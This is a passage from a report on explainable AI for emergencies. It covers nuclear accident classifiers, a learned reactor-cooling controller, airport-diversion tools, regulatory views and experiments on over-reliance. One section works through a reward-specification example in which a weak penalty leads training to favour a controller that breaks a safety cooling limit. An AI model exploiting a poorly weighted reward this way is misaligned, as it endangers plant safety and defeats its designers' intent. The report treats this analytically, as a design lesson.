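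Attribution is easier to use when people have time and know the right answer. Najar and Wang applied explanation methods to their models' misclassifications and checked the results against engineering principles. Such checks can show developers that a model relies on the wrong signal. During an accident, nobody can pick out the misclassified cases because what kind of accident is happening is not yet known.

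Language models could turn diagnostic results into sentences. Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States have used generative AI to present findings from PRO-AID, a tool that diagnoses faults, more clearly to operators, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*. Because a separate tool makes the diagnosis, a reader can check the sentences against it. If a language model makes the diagnosis too, its written reasoning is weaker evidence of how it reached that diagnosis. Adelard questions how far such "chain-of-thought" text demonstrates the rationale for a model's decision.

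### Tracking safety functions without a diagnosis

A different kind of tool would tell the crew the state of the critical safety functions without identifying the accident. Suppose the steam generators have lost their water supply, 48 tonnes of usable water remain, and 1.6 tonnes boil away each minute. The crew have about 30 minutes to restore the supply. If the true rate is somewhere between 1.2 and 2 tonnes a minute, they have between 24 and 40 minutes. The estimate is the same whether the cause is a failed pump, a closed valve or a maintenance error.

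| | Tool that names the accident | Tool that tracks safety functions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output | "Ruptured tube, 94 per cent" | "Steam-generator water: 24 to 40 minutes left" |
| Needed beforehand | Training runs for every accident on the list | Limits for each function, and sensors to measure it |
| Unfamiliar accident | May give a wrong name with high confidence | Still useful if the sensors are right |
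| How a crew can check it | Look for other signs of that accident | Read the water level and its rate of fall |
| Main benefit | Points to a specific recovery | Shows what is urgent and how much time is left |

Unlike the classifier, this tool doesn't depend on a correct diagnosis, but it does need a working measurement, and measurements can fail. It also won't identify a ruptured steam-generator tube, whereas a good classifier could, saving the crew several minutes. The classifier is most useful after the crew have secured the safety functions, when a wrong diagnosis is less likely to make them interrupt cooling.

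Tracking a function doesn't require machine learning. Programmed status trees already do much of it, and the sum above takes one division. A learned component might help by forecasting how the level will change or detecting when one sensor's readings conflict with the others. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes an exercise in which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, with regulators, plant operators and technologists, examined an example of such a tool that looked for anomalies in live plant data. The participants thought it might catch deviations early. They also suggested tight limits to keep such a tool from operating outside the conditions it was trained on.

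### A controller that learns by trial and error

Developers train a reinforcement-learning controller on a simulated plant. After each action, such as opening a valve slightly, the simulator calculates what happens next and a formula called the reward scores the result. Training favours actions that lead to a higher total score over the whole emergency.

The designers have to express what they want in that formula. Suppose they want to cool a reactor by 110°C, at no more than 55°C an hour to protect the reactor vessel. They subtract 1 point for every minute until the reactor is cool and $w$ points for every minute that it cools faster than the permitted rate.

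| Behaviour | Time taken | Total if $w = 20$ | Total if $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool at the permitted rate | 120 minutes | −120 | −120 |
| Cool twice as fast | 60 minutes | −1,260 | −90 |

Training favours the permitted rate when $w = 20$, but when $w = 0.5$ it favours breaking the limit, because finishing an hour early is worth more than the penalty. The designers specified the limit in both cases, but in the second they made the penalty too small to enforce it. Real tasks have many such penalties, and a bad balance between them is harder to see than in this table.

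Conventional software can enforce the limit separately by refusing any valve position that would cool the reactor too quickly. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators suggest bounding an AI system's outputs in this way. Bounding outputs works best where every permitted output is safe. Here, closing all the valves would respect the limit on cooling but leave the reactor with no way to lose its heat, so the software would need a minimum as well as a maximum.

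A learned controller has adjusted the power of a real reactor, though in calm conditions. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes an experiment on PUR1, a low-power reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Researchers first adjusted its power with an automatic control loop run from Idaho, then added a reinforcement-learning model. The system moved an auxiliary control rod to even out small power fluctuations, without manual control at the site. The reactor's own safety systems could override the controller throughout.

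*Machine Learning Could Enable Automated Microreactor Control* (James, 2025) reports that University of Michigan researchers applied deep reinforcement learning to controlling the power output of a microreactor design. The project did not test an emergency. Holding power steady means correcting small deviations around a familiar condition. In an emergency, the pump that the controller would normally use may have failed, and water that is usually liquid may be boiling. The training would be of little use then unless the simulator represented such conditions well.

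A controller's explanation is often less informative than a classifier's. Some designs can show the total reward predicted for each action, for example −40 for opening a valve and −65 for leaving it shut. An operator can tell from these figures that the model predicts a better outcome from opening the valve, but not what it predicts would go wrong if the valve stayed shut. A forecast from a separate plant model is more useful: "Opening the relief valve to 30 per cent. Cooling rate will reach 48°C an hour; limit 55." The operator can watch the cooling rate and see within minutes whether the forecast was right. The forecast does not explain why the network chose 30 per cent instead of 25, but that matters more to an investigator than to the crew.

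### A tool that ranks diversion airports

Pilots who need to land early must compare airports while flying the aircraft and dealing with the fault. Djartov cites a EUROCONTROL figure of about 28,000 diversions a year in European airspace, or 0.3 per cent of flights. Data on real emergencies are still scarce, and each emergency involves a different mix of weather, fuel, damage and nearby runways.

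Djartov therefore generated artificial scenarios from flight plans, airports, wind, weather, fuel and technical problems. A scoring function based on expert knowledge labelled the options, using hard constraints, which an airport must satisfy, and soft ones, which count for or against it. Djartov also added errors to the data to imitate the uncertainty of a real flight, then trained several kinds of model either to pick one airport (classification) or to rank them all.

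Ranking suited the problem better because it gives the crew a next choice if they discover that the recommended airport has just closed, or if they have information about it that the system lacks. The example below is invented.

| Airport | Flying time | Runway | Wind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 minutes | Long enough | Strong crosswind, within limits | Second, score 1.7 |
| B | 19 minutes | Long enough | Light | First, score 2.1 |
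| C | 9 minutes | Too short | Light | Excluded |

One common way to train a ranking model treats the difference between two scores as a probability that one option belongs above the other:

$$P(B \text{ above } A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_B - s_A)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.4}} \approx 0.60$$

A display that showed only "Divert to B" would hide how narrow B's lead is. Feature attribution can break the lead of 0.4 into 0.7 for the lighter wind minus 0.3 for the longer flight. A pilot who thinks the extra five minutes matter more than that, perhaps because a passenger is having a heart attack, has a good reason to choose A. The reason for excluding C is even better, because the pilot can confirm it by looking up the runway length.

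Pilots can follow these explanations more easily than those of the accident classifier because the inputs, such as a long flight, are themselves reasons for or against choosing an airport. The classifier's radiation readings are only clues to the accident. But the explanation can't show that the weights are right. The model learned from the experts' scoring function, so a high test score would mean that it reproduces their judgments, including any mistakes. The tool also can compare only the options it receives, so a list of airports would have excluded the river landing on Flight 1549.

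### How long would the explanations take to read?

The times below are calculated rather than measured. They assume that a person reads 200 words a minute and does nothing else, so they exclude any time needed for checking.

| System | A short explanation | Length | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident classifier | Name, percentage, warning if unfamiliar, main readings | 20 words | 6 seconds |
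| Learned controller | Action, forecast and nearest limit | 25 words | 7.5 seconds for each action |
| Diversion tool | Three airports, with the main reason for each position | 60 words | 18 seconds |

All three would take longer than the five seconds a pilot has to start responding to a collision advisory. Eighteen seconds is reasonable for a diversion if the aircraft is flying steadily, and six is easily short enough for a 30-minute diagnosis. The controller is a different problem because it keeps acting. If it adjusted a valve every second for ten minutes and explained each adjustment in 25 words, the operator would have 15,000 words to read, which would take 75 minutes. It would have to report only changes of plan and approaching limits immediately, and save the rest for later. Testing whether explanations of any length improve people's decisions requires experiments with users.

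### What regulators ask for

The 2024 joint paper by the regulators CNSC, ONR and NRC classifies AI systems by how much autonomy they have and how much harm a failure could do. It distinguishes two groups among the systems whose failure could significantly affect safety. In the first, people can verify the output before anyone acts on it, as with a tool that helps design a safety system. In the second, which might include AI control and protection algorithms, people may be unable to verify the output within a reasonable time. An explanation that arrives too late to check is not a safeguard, so either the AI has to work properly or sturdier equipment has to limit the effect of its failure.

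The paper describes its principles as "neither requirements nor guidance" and offers no ready-made standard for an AI adviser in a control room. An operating company would have to find the existing standards for control rooms and safety software, work out where they don't fit, and deal with the remaining risk. The regulators also noted that no method existed for calculating how often an AI component would fail. They warned that operators might second-guess all of a system's decisions because they distrust it, or stop checking them because they trust it completely.

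Adelard generally rates advisory systems as lower risk than systems that act, but points out that an advisory system could still be dangerous if it misled operators about a critical decision. It recommends that Britain's regulatory framework cover systems with at most limited control before fully autonomous ones. The greater the safety claim a company makes for a system, the more explainable ONR expects the system to be. A company would therefore need to explain less about a classifier that runs alongside conventional protection than about one that the protection depends on. ONR has also discussed four industry examples with more than 20 people from ten organisations. ONR (2026) published the findings in May, but they are not a formal regulatory position.

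In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, with some gaps. A page the NRC updated in November 2026 repeats that conclusion and describes the review as a foundation for future work. Explanation is one of the less settled parts. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) quotes Matt Dennis of the NRC as saying that matters get "a little more nuanced" when the agency has to verify explainability. Nuclear Engineering International lists training and human factors among the gaps.

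For uses with higher safety consequences, participants in the Nuclear Energy Agency's exercise wanted AI to be as explainable as possible but found explainability alone insufficient, Nuclear News reported. They suggested checking the AI's output against programmed rules or a physics model. For the cooling controller, that might mean calculating the expected cooling rate independently and rejecting an action if the AI's output disagrees with the result.

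In aviation, EASA's approach is to match explanations to the user's needs. This would allow a diversion tool to give reasons immediately and a faster system to give them after the event. EASA's guidance for systems with full authority was still a proposal in the summer of 2026.

As adopted in 2024, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human overseers' ability to intervene in a high-risk AI system as well as to understand it. Where appropriate, they must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The 2024 text left civil aviation equipment largely to aviation law.

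An AI that only gives advice is easy to stop, since the pilot can turn off the display and choose an airport without it. Stopping an AI that is halfway through cooling a reactor is harder, because the software may halt correctly but leave a valve open with nobody regulating the flow. A conventional controller or the crew must be ready to take over at that moment, and will need the valve's position, the cooling rate and the AI's next planned action.

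## Do explanations help people who must decide within seconds or minutes?

Few experiments have asked trained people to use an AI system's explanations under time pressure. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, examined in detail 25 recent studies of AI support for control-room operators. Seven dealt with explainability, and 11 included a user-centred assessment. Experiments in medicine, aviation and process control provide some of the missing evidence, but they rarely isolate the effect of an explanation by comparing the same advice with and without it.

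### Two minutes to decide on a transfusion

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 trauma clinicians, nearly all doctors, on 12 simulated cases of injured children. A recorded voice described each child's condition for about a minute and a half. The clinicians had until 30 seconds after the voice stopped to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, neurosurgery, both or neither.

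In three cases, the participants had no AI support. In another three, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the display also showed a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment once the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI to control its accuracy and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

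| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Summary alone against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Summary and recommendation against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Summary and recommendation against summary alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

An odds ratio of 1.80 would raise a 55 per cent chance of a correct decision to about 69 per cent. Only the comparison between the full display and no AI was statistically significant.

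The summary was the closest thing to an explanation in this experiment, because it showed the findings behind the recommendation. By itself it did not measurably improve decisions, though the interval was wide enough to include a useful benefit. Every clinician who saw a recommendation also saw the summary, so the experiment cannot show whether the summary made the recommendation more useful.

It is also unclear how much the recommendation contributed. In 134 of 408 decisions, the clinicians had moved on before it appeared. When they settled on an answer while the voice was still speaking, they were right 64 per cent of the time in the cases with recommendations, 55 per cent with the summary alone and 56 per cent with no AI. Yet the two displays worked the same way up to that point. Part of the gap arises because this group excludes clinicians who later corrected a wrong answer, but there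 were too few corrections to explain all of it. Chance may account for some of the rest.

The clinicians seldom changed their minds after seeing the advice. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one 15 times after a correct recommendation, and from right to wrong only twice after an incorrect one. Twelve said they had ignored the recommendations altogether.

These clinicians worked alone at a computer, whereas real emergency crews divide the work and talk constantly. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians about how AI might fit into that teamwork. The clinicians worried that it would disrupt the shared awareness that lets a crew coordinate, and were also concerned about reliability, legal liability and their own autonomy. The interviews don't measure whether AI has these effects, but they point to a possible problem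 that an experiment on individuals would miss. An explanation that helps the person reading the screen may also stop that person from listening to a colleague.

### Faster operators who knew less about the plant

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared chemical engineering graduate students who had AI support with others who did not, in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. Each of the 47 students dealt with three scenarios lasting 15 to 18 minutes. The AI combined a model of causes and probabilities, built from expert knowledge, with a reinforcement-learning system that suggested specific control values.

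Students with the AI reacted sooner, brought the plant under control faster and followed the operating instructions more accurately than students without it. They also had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload, but scored lower on questionnaires about situation awareness. The consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. Eye-tracking showed that during a critical alarm, students with the AI looked more at its suggestion than at the written procedure.

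Among students who had the AI, those who found its suggestions easier to understand tended to score higher on one measure of awareness. Explanations might have kept them better informed, or students who already understood the plant might have found the suggestions clearer. The researchers call their analysis exploratory, and their stated group sizes, 23 and 25, add up to 48 rather than 47.

The experiment treated the AI's suggestions as optimal, so the students never had to catch a bad one, and their lower awareness did little visible harm. Lower awareness would matter more if the AI were wrong, because operators would then have to notice the problem themselves.

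### What a timer does to reliance

Earlier laboratory studies did include wrong advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) recruited online workers to prescribe medicines for imaginary sick aliens. Each puzzle listed symptoms and rules linking them to medicines. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, always with a short reason.

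In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with on-screen timers and some without. One group saw the AI's advice with the puzzle. Another had to answer first and could revise after seeing the advice. The score below gives full credit for the best medicine and half for the second-best. Over-reliance is the share of second-best or wrong recommendations that people followed.

| Support | Timer | Seconds per puzzle | Score | Over-reliance |
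|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | 86 | 66% | n/a |
| No AI | Yes | 44 | 51% | n/a |
| Advice shown at once | No | 76 | 77% | 41% |
| Advice shown at once | Yes | 41 | 74% | 59% |
| Own answer first | No | 79 | 79% | 36% |
| Own answer first | Yes | 55 | 76% | 44% |

The timer made people who saw the AI's advice immediately much more likely to follow it when it was poor. Even so, their average score hardly fell, while people without AI did far worse under the timer. The AI alone would have scored 70 per cent. Relying on it more was a reasonable response to having less time, although it made people more vulnerable to its mistakes.

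The researchers had first switched the timer on and off for each of 159 people and found no significant rise in over-reliance. After working under the timer, people kept working quickly once it was gone. A crew that practises only under extreme time pressure might also carry its shortcuts into emergencies that allow more time, though the researchers did not test this.

Time pressure does not always make people follow an AI. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants made an initial decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, and were more likely to accept it when they had longer to make the final decision. In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, summarised by Mastrianni and colleagues, participants saw the AI's prediction first, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong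 predictions. In both cases, people short of time tended to stay with whichever view came first, the AI's or their own. The order in which a display presents information may therefore matter as much as the explanations it gives.

### Do reasons protect people from bad advice?

Airline pilots took part in a more realistic test. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, put 32 of them in a simulated Airbus A320 with a tablet that compared diversion airports. Its recommendations came from a programmed scoring function, not a learned system, but it used so many criteria that pilots would have had trouble tracing a result. The researchers divided the pilots into groups of eight:

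- One group had a plain table of airports.
- Another also received up to three recommendations when an emergency began. Yellow and red highlights showed which criteria each airport barely met or failed.
- A third received no recommendations, but had highlights both in normal flight and in the emergency.
- The last had highlights in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before the pilots were due to land there. The AI tool recommended Hanover, which looked good on every criterion in the table. But other flights bound for Hamburg were also diverting to Hanover, and the tool had no data on traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the tool considered nothing outside the table. They counted pilots who chose Hanover without thinking about traffic as over-reliant.

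| Version of the tool | Over-reliant pilots |
|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Highlights throughout the flight | 4 of 8 |
| Highlights in normal flight, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between the plain table and the recommendations was statistically significant, and its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small. The confidence interval for the sixfold increase runs from slightly below 1 to about 39. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that showing the basis for a recommendation is enough to prevent over-reliance. The highlights accurately showed how Hanover met the tool's criteria, but they didn't remind the pilots of the criterion missing from the tool.

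The highlights also drew attention to an unimportant detail, slightly wet runways. The tool marked these in red, including those at Berlin, which was a good alternative. Pilots knew that the runway condition was acceptable, but many found the red hard to ignore. Pilots who saw the same information in the plain table dismissed it with a brief comment or none at all.

This scenario was the least urgent of the three in the experiment. The pilots had time to think about traffic, but most of those who received recommendations did not think about it. More time lets people question advice, but they still need something to prompt them to do so.

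Studies of people who were not under time pressure have also produced mixed results. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations led people, even experts, to trust an AI blindly, and others in which explanations reduced over-reliance under certain conditions. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that explanations may work better when tasks are difficult or more is at stake, because people then have more reason to engage with them. An emergency raises the stakes but also leaves people less time to check an explanation.

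The alien puzzles also show that an accurate explanation can support a poor decision. The second-best medicine was a valid treatment, so a person who checked it against the rules would have found nothing wrong with it, even though a better one was available.

This evidence does not prove the general claim that explanations reduce over-reliance. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that an explanation might help if it reveals the AI's specific mistake and the person has time to check it. "Traffic at Hanover not considered" would have met those conditions better than another list of the criteria Hanover satisfied, but Zhang and colleagues did not test such a message.

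### Do explanations take too long?

In these experiments, AI support with explanatory information did not measurably slow people down compared with having no AI, unless they had to answer before seeing the advice. The trauma clinicians took about as long with either display as without one. Under the timer, online workers who saw advice and a reason immediately took 41 seconds per puzzle, compared with 44 seconds for those working without AI. Those who had to answer first took 55 seconds.

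Pilots often decided faster with the tools. After a simulated engine failure, pilots who received recommendations chose an airport about 85 seconds sooner on average than those with the plain table. Pilots with highlights throughout were 99 seconds faster, and those who had highlights before the emergency and recommendations during it were 119 seconds faster. The evidence is weaker for the 85-second difference than for the other two. When Hamburg airport closed and the pilots were in no hurry, the tools made no significant difference to decision time.

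These results are evidence that explanatory displays are not always too slow for an emergency. The explanations may still have added some delay, because a good recommendation might have saved even more time if it had come alone. The reason given in the alien puzzle was also a single line that people could check on the screen, so the results may not apply to long text or a chart of fifty sensor contributions.

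The shortest of these tasks allowed tens of seconds, so none was as urgent as responding to a resolution advisory, which leaves too little time to read even a short explanation before the first action. When people have several minutes, whether the explanation changes what they do matters more than whether they have time to read it.

Advice can slow people down if they feel obliged to verify it. In the pilots' most urgent scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and Europe, and the system recommended Casablanca. Pilots who received only the recommendation took about 82 seconds longer than those who had also used the highlights in normal flight, although the statistical evidence for this difference is fairly weak. The pilots without earlier support had to work out whether they agreed with the recommendation.

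### Asking for the person's own judgment first

Designers can try to reduce over-reliance by hiding the AI's advice until a person has made a provisional decision. The person then has an independent view to compare with the advice. When people solved the alien puzzles under time pressure, this lowered over-reliance from 59 to 44 per cent but added 14 seconds per puzzle. The score rose by only two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

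The reduction in over-reliance did not improve decisions much because people who commit to an answer first may also reject good advice. Mastrianni and colleagues report that this kind of design can make users less likely to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong, and that users find it less useful. But among people who tended to over-rely on the AI, asking for their own answer first raised accuracy on hard puzzles under the timer from 55 to 70 per cent. The others did about as well, and worked faster, when they saw the advice immediately.

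The waiting model from earlier in the report gives a rough idea of when such a delay is affordable. Suppose that a wrong decision and the damage from delay cost the same. If seeing the advice at once gives a chance $p_0$ of a correct decision, and answering first raises it to $p_1$ but takes an extra time $d$, the delay pays only if the average time to damage is longer than

$$\frac{d}{\ln(p_1/p_0)}$$

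The threshold is about nine minutes with the average puzzle scores of 74 and 76 per cent and a 14-second delay. For people who over-relied on the AI when puzzles were hard, it falls to about a minute and a half with a 23-second delay, the average gap when the same people received a mixture of both designs. These figures come from online puzzles and should not be used to set the timing of a real display, but they illustrate that a short delay can be worthwhile for the users who most need it even when it isn't for most users.

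A delay does less harm if people have other work to do in the meantime. An accident classifier could wait to show its answer until a reactor crew has finished the first checks after a trip and recorded what they suspect. A pilot with a failed engine has to secure it before choosing an airport, and securing it took several minutes in the simulator. In the trauma experiment, the recommendations arrived after the verbal report, when many clinicians had already made a decision, and this did not make the clinicians take longer to decide.

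In some settings, the timing of AI advice does not affect how quickly people read an image. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared people who saw AI findings together with an X-ray image and people who gave their own reading first. Swaroop and colleagues report that the two arrangements took about the same time. But unlike an X-ray image, a bleeding patient's condition changes during the assessment. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that late advice can draw on more information but may arrive after the team has begun preparing the wrong treatment. If the clinicians' own delay is harming the patient, the system may have to give its advice before they reach their own judgment.

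Pilots already use a version of this method with each other. One captain in the study by Zhang and colleagues described holding back an opinion so that the first officer would give an independent one. The simulator results weakly support doing the same with AI. In the group that received only recommendations, three pilots set the recommendations aside and came up with their own options, and the only two who thought of the traffic at Hanover were among these three. However, the three chose to work this way rather than being assigned to it, so they may have been more careful than the others.

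Whatever the design, the system should not withhold an urgent holding action, such as restoring a reactor's cooling water.

### Building understanding before the emergency

Pilots have questioned whether they should be judging an AI's reliability during an emergency. For *Resilience Through Appropriation* (2023), Zhang, Storath and colleagues interviewed eight experienced pilots about two mock-up diversion tools. One ranked airports after an emergency began, and the other highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight.

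Seven of the eight participants said they needed to be able to rely on the system and did not want to think about whether it was correct while making the decision. One said that doing so "occupies me more than making the decision myself". But six said they would double-check its output, and five said they would form their own view before consulting it.

These positions are easier to reconcile if most of the checking happens earlier. Pilots already plan for a possible diversion while everything is normal, by watching the weather and keeping an alternative airport in mind. Five of the eight said they would value a tool that helped them do this. Using it on ordinary flights would also help them get used to it, which matters because diversions seem to be rare. One pilot recalled only four or five in twelve years.

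The simulator study tested this idea a year later. Eight pilots had highlights in normal flight and a recommendation in the emergency, when a passenger had a heart attack. Six of them used the recommendation to confirm a choice they already had in mind. Several had prepared for Casablanca before anyone fell ill. They knew from their own planning why it was a good option, so they needed less explanation from the system.

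Preparation was less useful in the other scenarios. The engine failure kept the pilots busy for several minutes, and by then the aircraft had moved far enough that their earlier plan was out of date. When Hamburg airport closed, they needed another airport convenient for Hamburg, but they had mostly prepared for an urgent landing. Preparing for a particular emergency, like writing a procedure for a particular accident, helps less when something different happens.

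Learning what a tool leaves out should help in more events than learning why it made one recommendation. In the exit interviews, 17 of the 32 pilots wanted to know what the system took into account, for instance whether its fuel estimate included the final reserves. Only three asked why it had made a particular recommendation. An instructor can answer the question about fuel during ground training, and the answer stays the same until somebody changes the software. The reason for a specific recommendation can't be explained in advance because it depends on the day's weather, fuel and aircraft position.

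Rehearsed actions also seem to hold up better under stress than more complex thinking. Hou and colleagues cite an experiment by LeBlanc and colleagues in which paramedics treated a simulated cardiac patient. Under high stress, the paramedics still performed well-practised checklist actions, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. A crew could therefore rehearse a short response to doubtful advice, such as returning to the symptom-based procedure, instead of relying on someone to analyse a chart of sensor contributions during an accident.

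*Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) recommends that teams of people and AI systems prepare routines, practise them in realistic scenarios and agree in advance how much information the system should give under pressure. These recommendations come from a literature review and expert workshops, not from a trial of teams that had prepared in this way.

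Explanations could be more useful in preparing for an emergency than during one. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment in which online workers made decisions about nutrition. Those who saw an AI's explanations without its recommendations learned more than those who had no AI. Those who received a recommendation after making their own decision learned nothing extra. An operator might likewise learn more from studying why a classifier confused two accidents than from being told the right answer.

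People may follow a system in an emergency even after seeing it fail. In a 2016 experiment at Georgia Tech, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people through a building. They then set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reported that only errors during the emergency itself persuaded people not to follow the robot, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Wagner (2024), one of Robinette's co-authors, likewise said in a later talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, that people tend to overtrust robots in evacuations.

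The participants had experienced the robot's failure, but nobody had taught them what the failure meant or what to do instead. Training for an AI adviser would need to teach both. It could include simulator sessions in which the AI gives plausible but wrong advice, so that trainees practise recognising the signs and switching to another source. None of these studies tested whether such training works better than an explanation during the emergency.

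### Can students and simulators stand in for crews in danger?

The online workers had all the information they needed on one screen and risked losing only a small bonus. Their task of treating aliens was also unfamiliar, whereas a pilot or reactor operator can recognise familiar patterns and may notice that the advice looks odd. Swaroop and colleagues note that experts sometimes behave like online participants, but nobody knows whether this still holds under time pressure. The study is most useful for showing how a change in timing can alter reliance, and its exact percentages are unlikely to apply to real emergencies.

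Graduate students are more like newly trained operators than experienced ones. Studies with professionals avoid this problem but have other limitations. Thirty of the 32 pilots in the simulator were first officers, and each decided without a second pilot. They had to think aloud and did not have to fly the diversion they chose. Mastrianni and colleagues deliberately chose difficult, borderline cases, so their accuracy figures do not represent an ordinary day in a trauma unit.

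Fear is the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. Robinette's participants were mostly students and may have realised that the fire was fake, or followed the robot out of politeness. Real danger might make people keep trusting a machine that seems certain, or fall back on their training and ignore the screen. We cannot tell from these experiments which is more common.

Trials during real emergencies avoid these problems. In a Copenhagen trial published in 2021, Blomberg and colleagues randomly assigned emergency calls so that dispatchers either did or did not receive an alert when a machine-learning model suspected a cardiac arrest. The alerts did not significantly improve dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrests, even though the model alone detected more of them than the dispatchers did. The trial tested alerts rather than explanations, but it shows that good advice can change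 little even when it reaches a trained person in a real emergency.

Failures in a simulator are probably better evidence about real emergencies than successes. If professional pilots with plenty of time overlook a factor that the tool leaves out, they are unlikely to notice it when they also have to deal with smoke, noise and a second fault. A display that improves decisions in a quiet room may not improve them in a cockpit or control room, where conditions are harder.

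## What goes wrong when the automatic response is mistaken or misread?

At Three Mile Island, operators overrode an automatic response that was right. An automatic response can also be wrong, or right for a different reason than the one the system reports, and people may have only seconds or minutes to find out. The error can be in the reported reason, in the reading that triggered the response, or in the designers' idea of a safe state.

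### A safe landing with a false explanation

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-propeller plane, left Aspen, Colorado, at 1:43 p.m. with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin lost pressure. People can pass out within minutes at that height, so both pilots put on oxygen masks. The Garmin Autoland emergency system then took control and landed the plane near Denver at about 2:20.

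According to *King Air autolands in Colorado*, a report by the US pilots' association AOPA, the control tower at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport began keeping other aircraft away at 2:05, when the King Air was level at 18,000 feet over high terrain, about 25 nautical miles out. Some minutes later, a computer-generated voice on the tower frequency gave the aircraft's call sign, announced "pilot incapacitation" and named the runway. About a minute before touchdown, the controller cleared the aircraft to land on any runway, without knowing whether anyone aboard could hear.

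Both pilots were conscious. Their company, Buffalo River Aviation, said in a statement reprinted in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) that they had chosen to leave the system on. They were in cloud and ice over mountains, and they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They also had to accept all of the system's help or none of it. The company said the pilots monitored the flight and were ready to take over.

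Autoland is programmed automation, and its activation sequence explains the false message. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a loss of pressure first starts an emergency descent to 15,000 feet, or to another height chosen by the aircraft's manufacturer. If nobody has switched off the descent mode by the time the aircraft reaches that height, Autoland activates. Automatic activation includes a two-minute delay in which the pilots can cancel it. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* says that the system checks for a response from the pilot after the descent and activates Autoland only if there is none. Long inactivity or erratic flying can also trigger Autoland, and anyone aboard can start it with a button.

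The equipment detects low cabin pressure and a lack of pilot input, and its designers treated the combination as incapacitation. It doesn't measure whether the pilots are conscious, so it can't distinguish pilots who have passed out from pilots who are deliberately leaving the controls alone. The scripted message is the same in both cases.

Once active, Autoland looks for an airport within 200 nautical miles, or within the aircraft's remaining range if that is shorter. The airport must have a published satellite-based approach and a long enough runway, and the software also weighs distance, terrain, wind and weather. Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot* reports that the choice takes three-tenths of a second. Because engineers wrote the rules, they should be able to retrace why the software picked a particular airport.

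### Why the designers assumed that nobody was flying

Garmin's Phil Straub told The Air Current, an aviation news site, that the company designed Autoland for a "post-catastrophic" event. An aircraft without a working pilot will probably crash, so even an imperfect system greatly improves the odds of survival. For that reason, the FAA and EASA accepted lower reliability than they require of airliners' automatic landing systems, which need two or three sets of key equipment. Garmin believed the full requirements would make the system impractical for small aircraft.

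The argument for using Autoland changes when the pilots are able to fly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Autoland fails once in 1,000 landings. If the crew are unconscious, it cuts the chance of a crash from nearly certain to 0.1 per cent. If they are conscious and would crash in one such emergency in 10,000, handing over control makes a crash ten times as likely. Pilots who monitor the system can recover from some of its failures, but perhaps not from one just above the runway. In ice and cloud with an unexplained pressure failure, the crew are also more likely than usual to make a mistake. Neither the King Air crew nor the public had the actual failure rates needed to judge whether the crew chose well.

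The King Air's flight manual supplement limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. *Emergency Autoland* (Franklin, 2021), an article published by EASA, also advises against using it when the pilot is fully capable of landing. But US regulations let a captain deviate from any rule to the extent an emergency requires, and Buffalo River Aviation relied on that authority.

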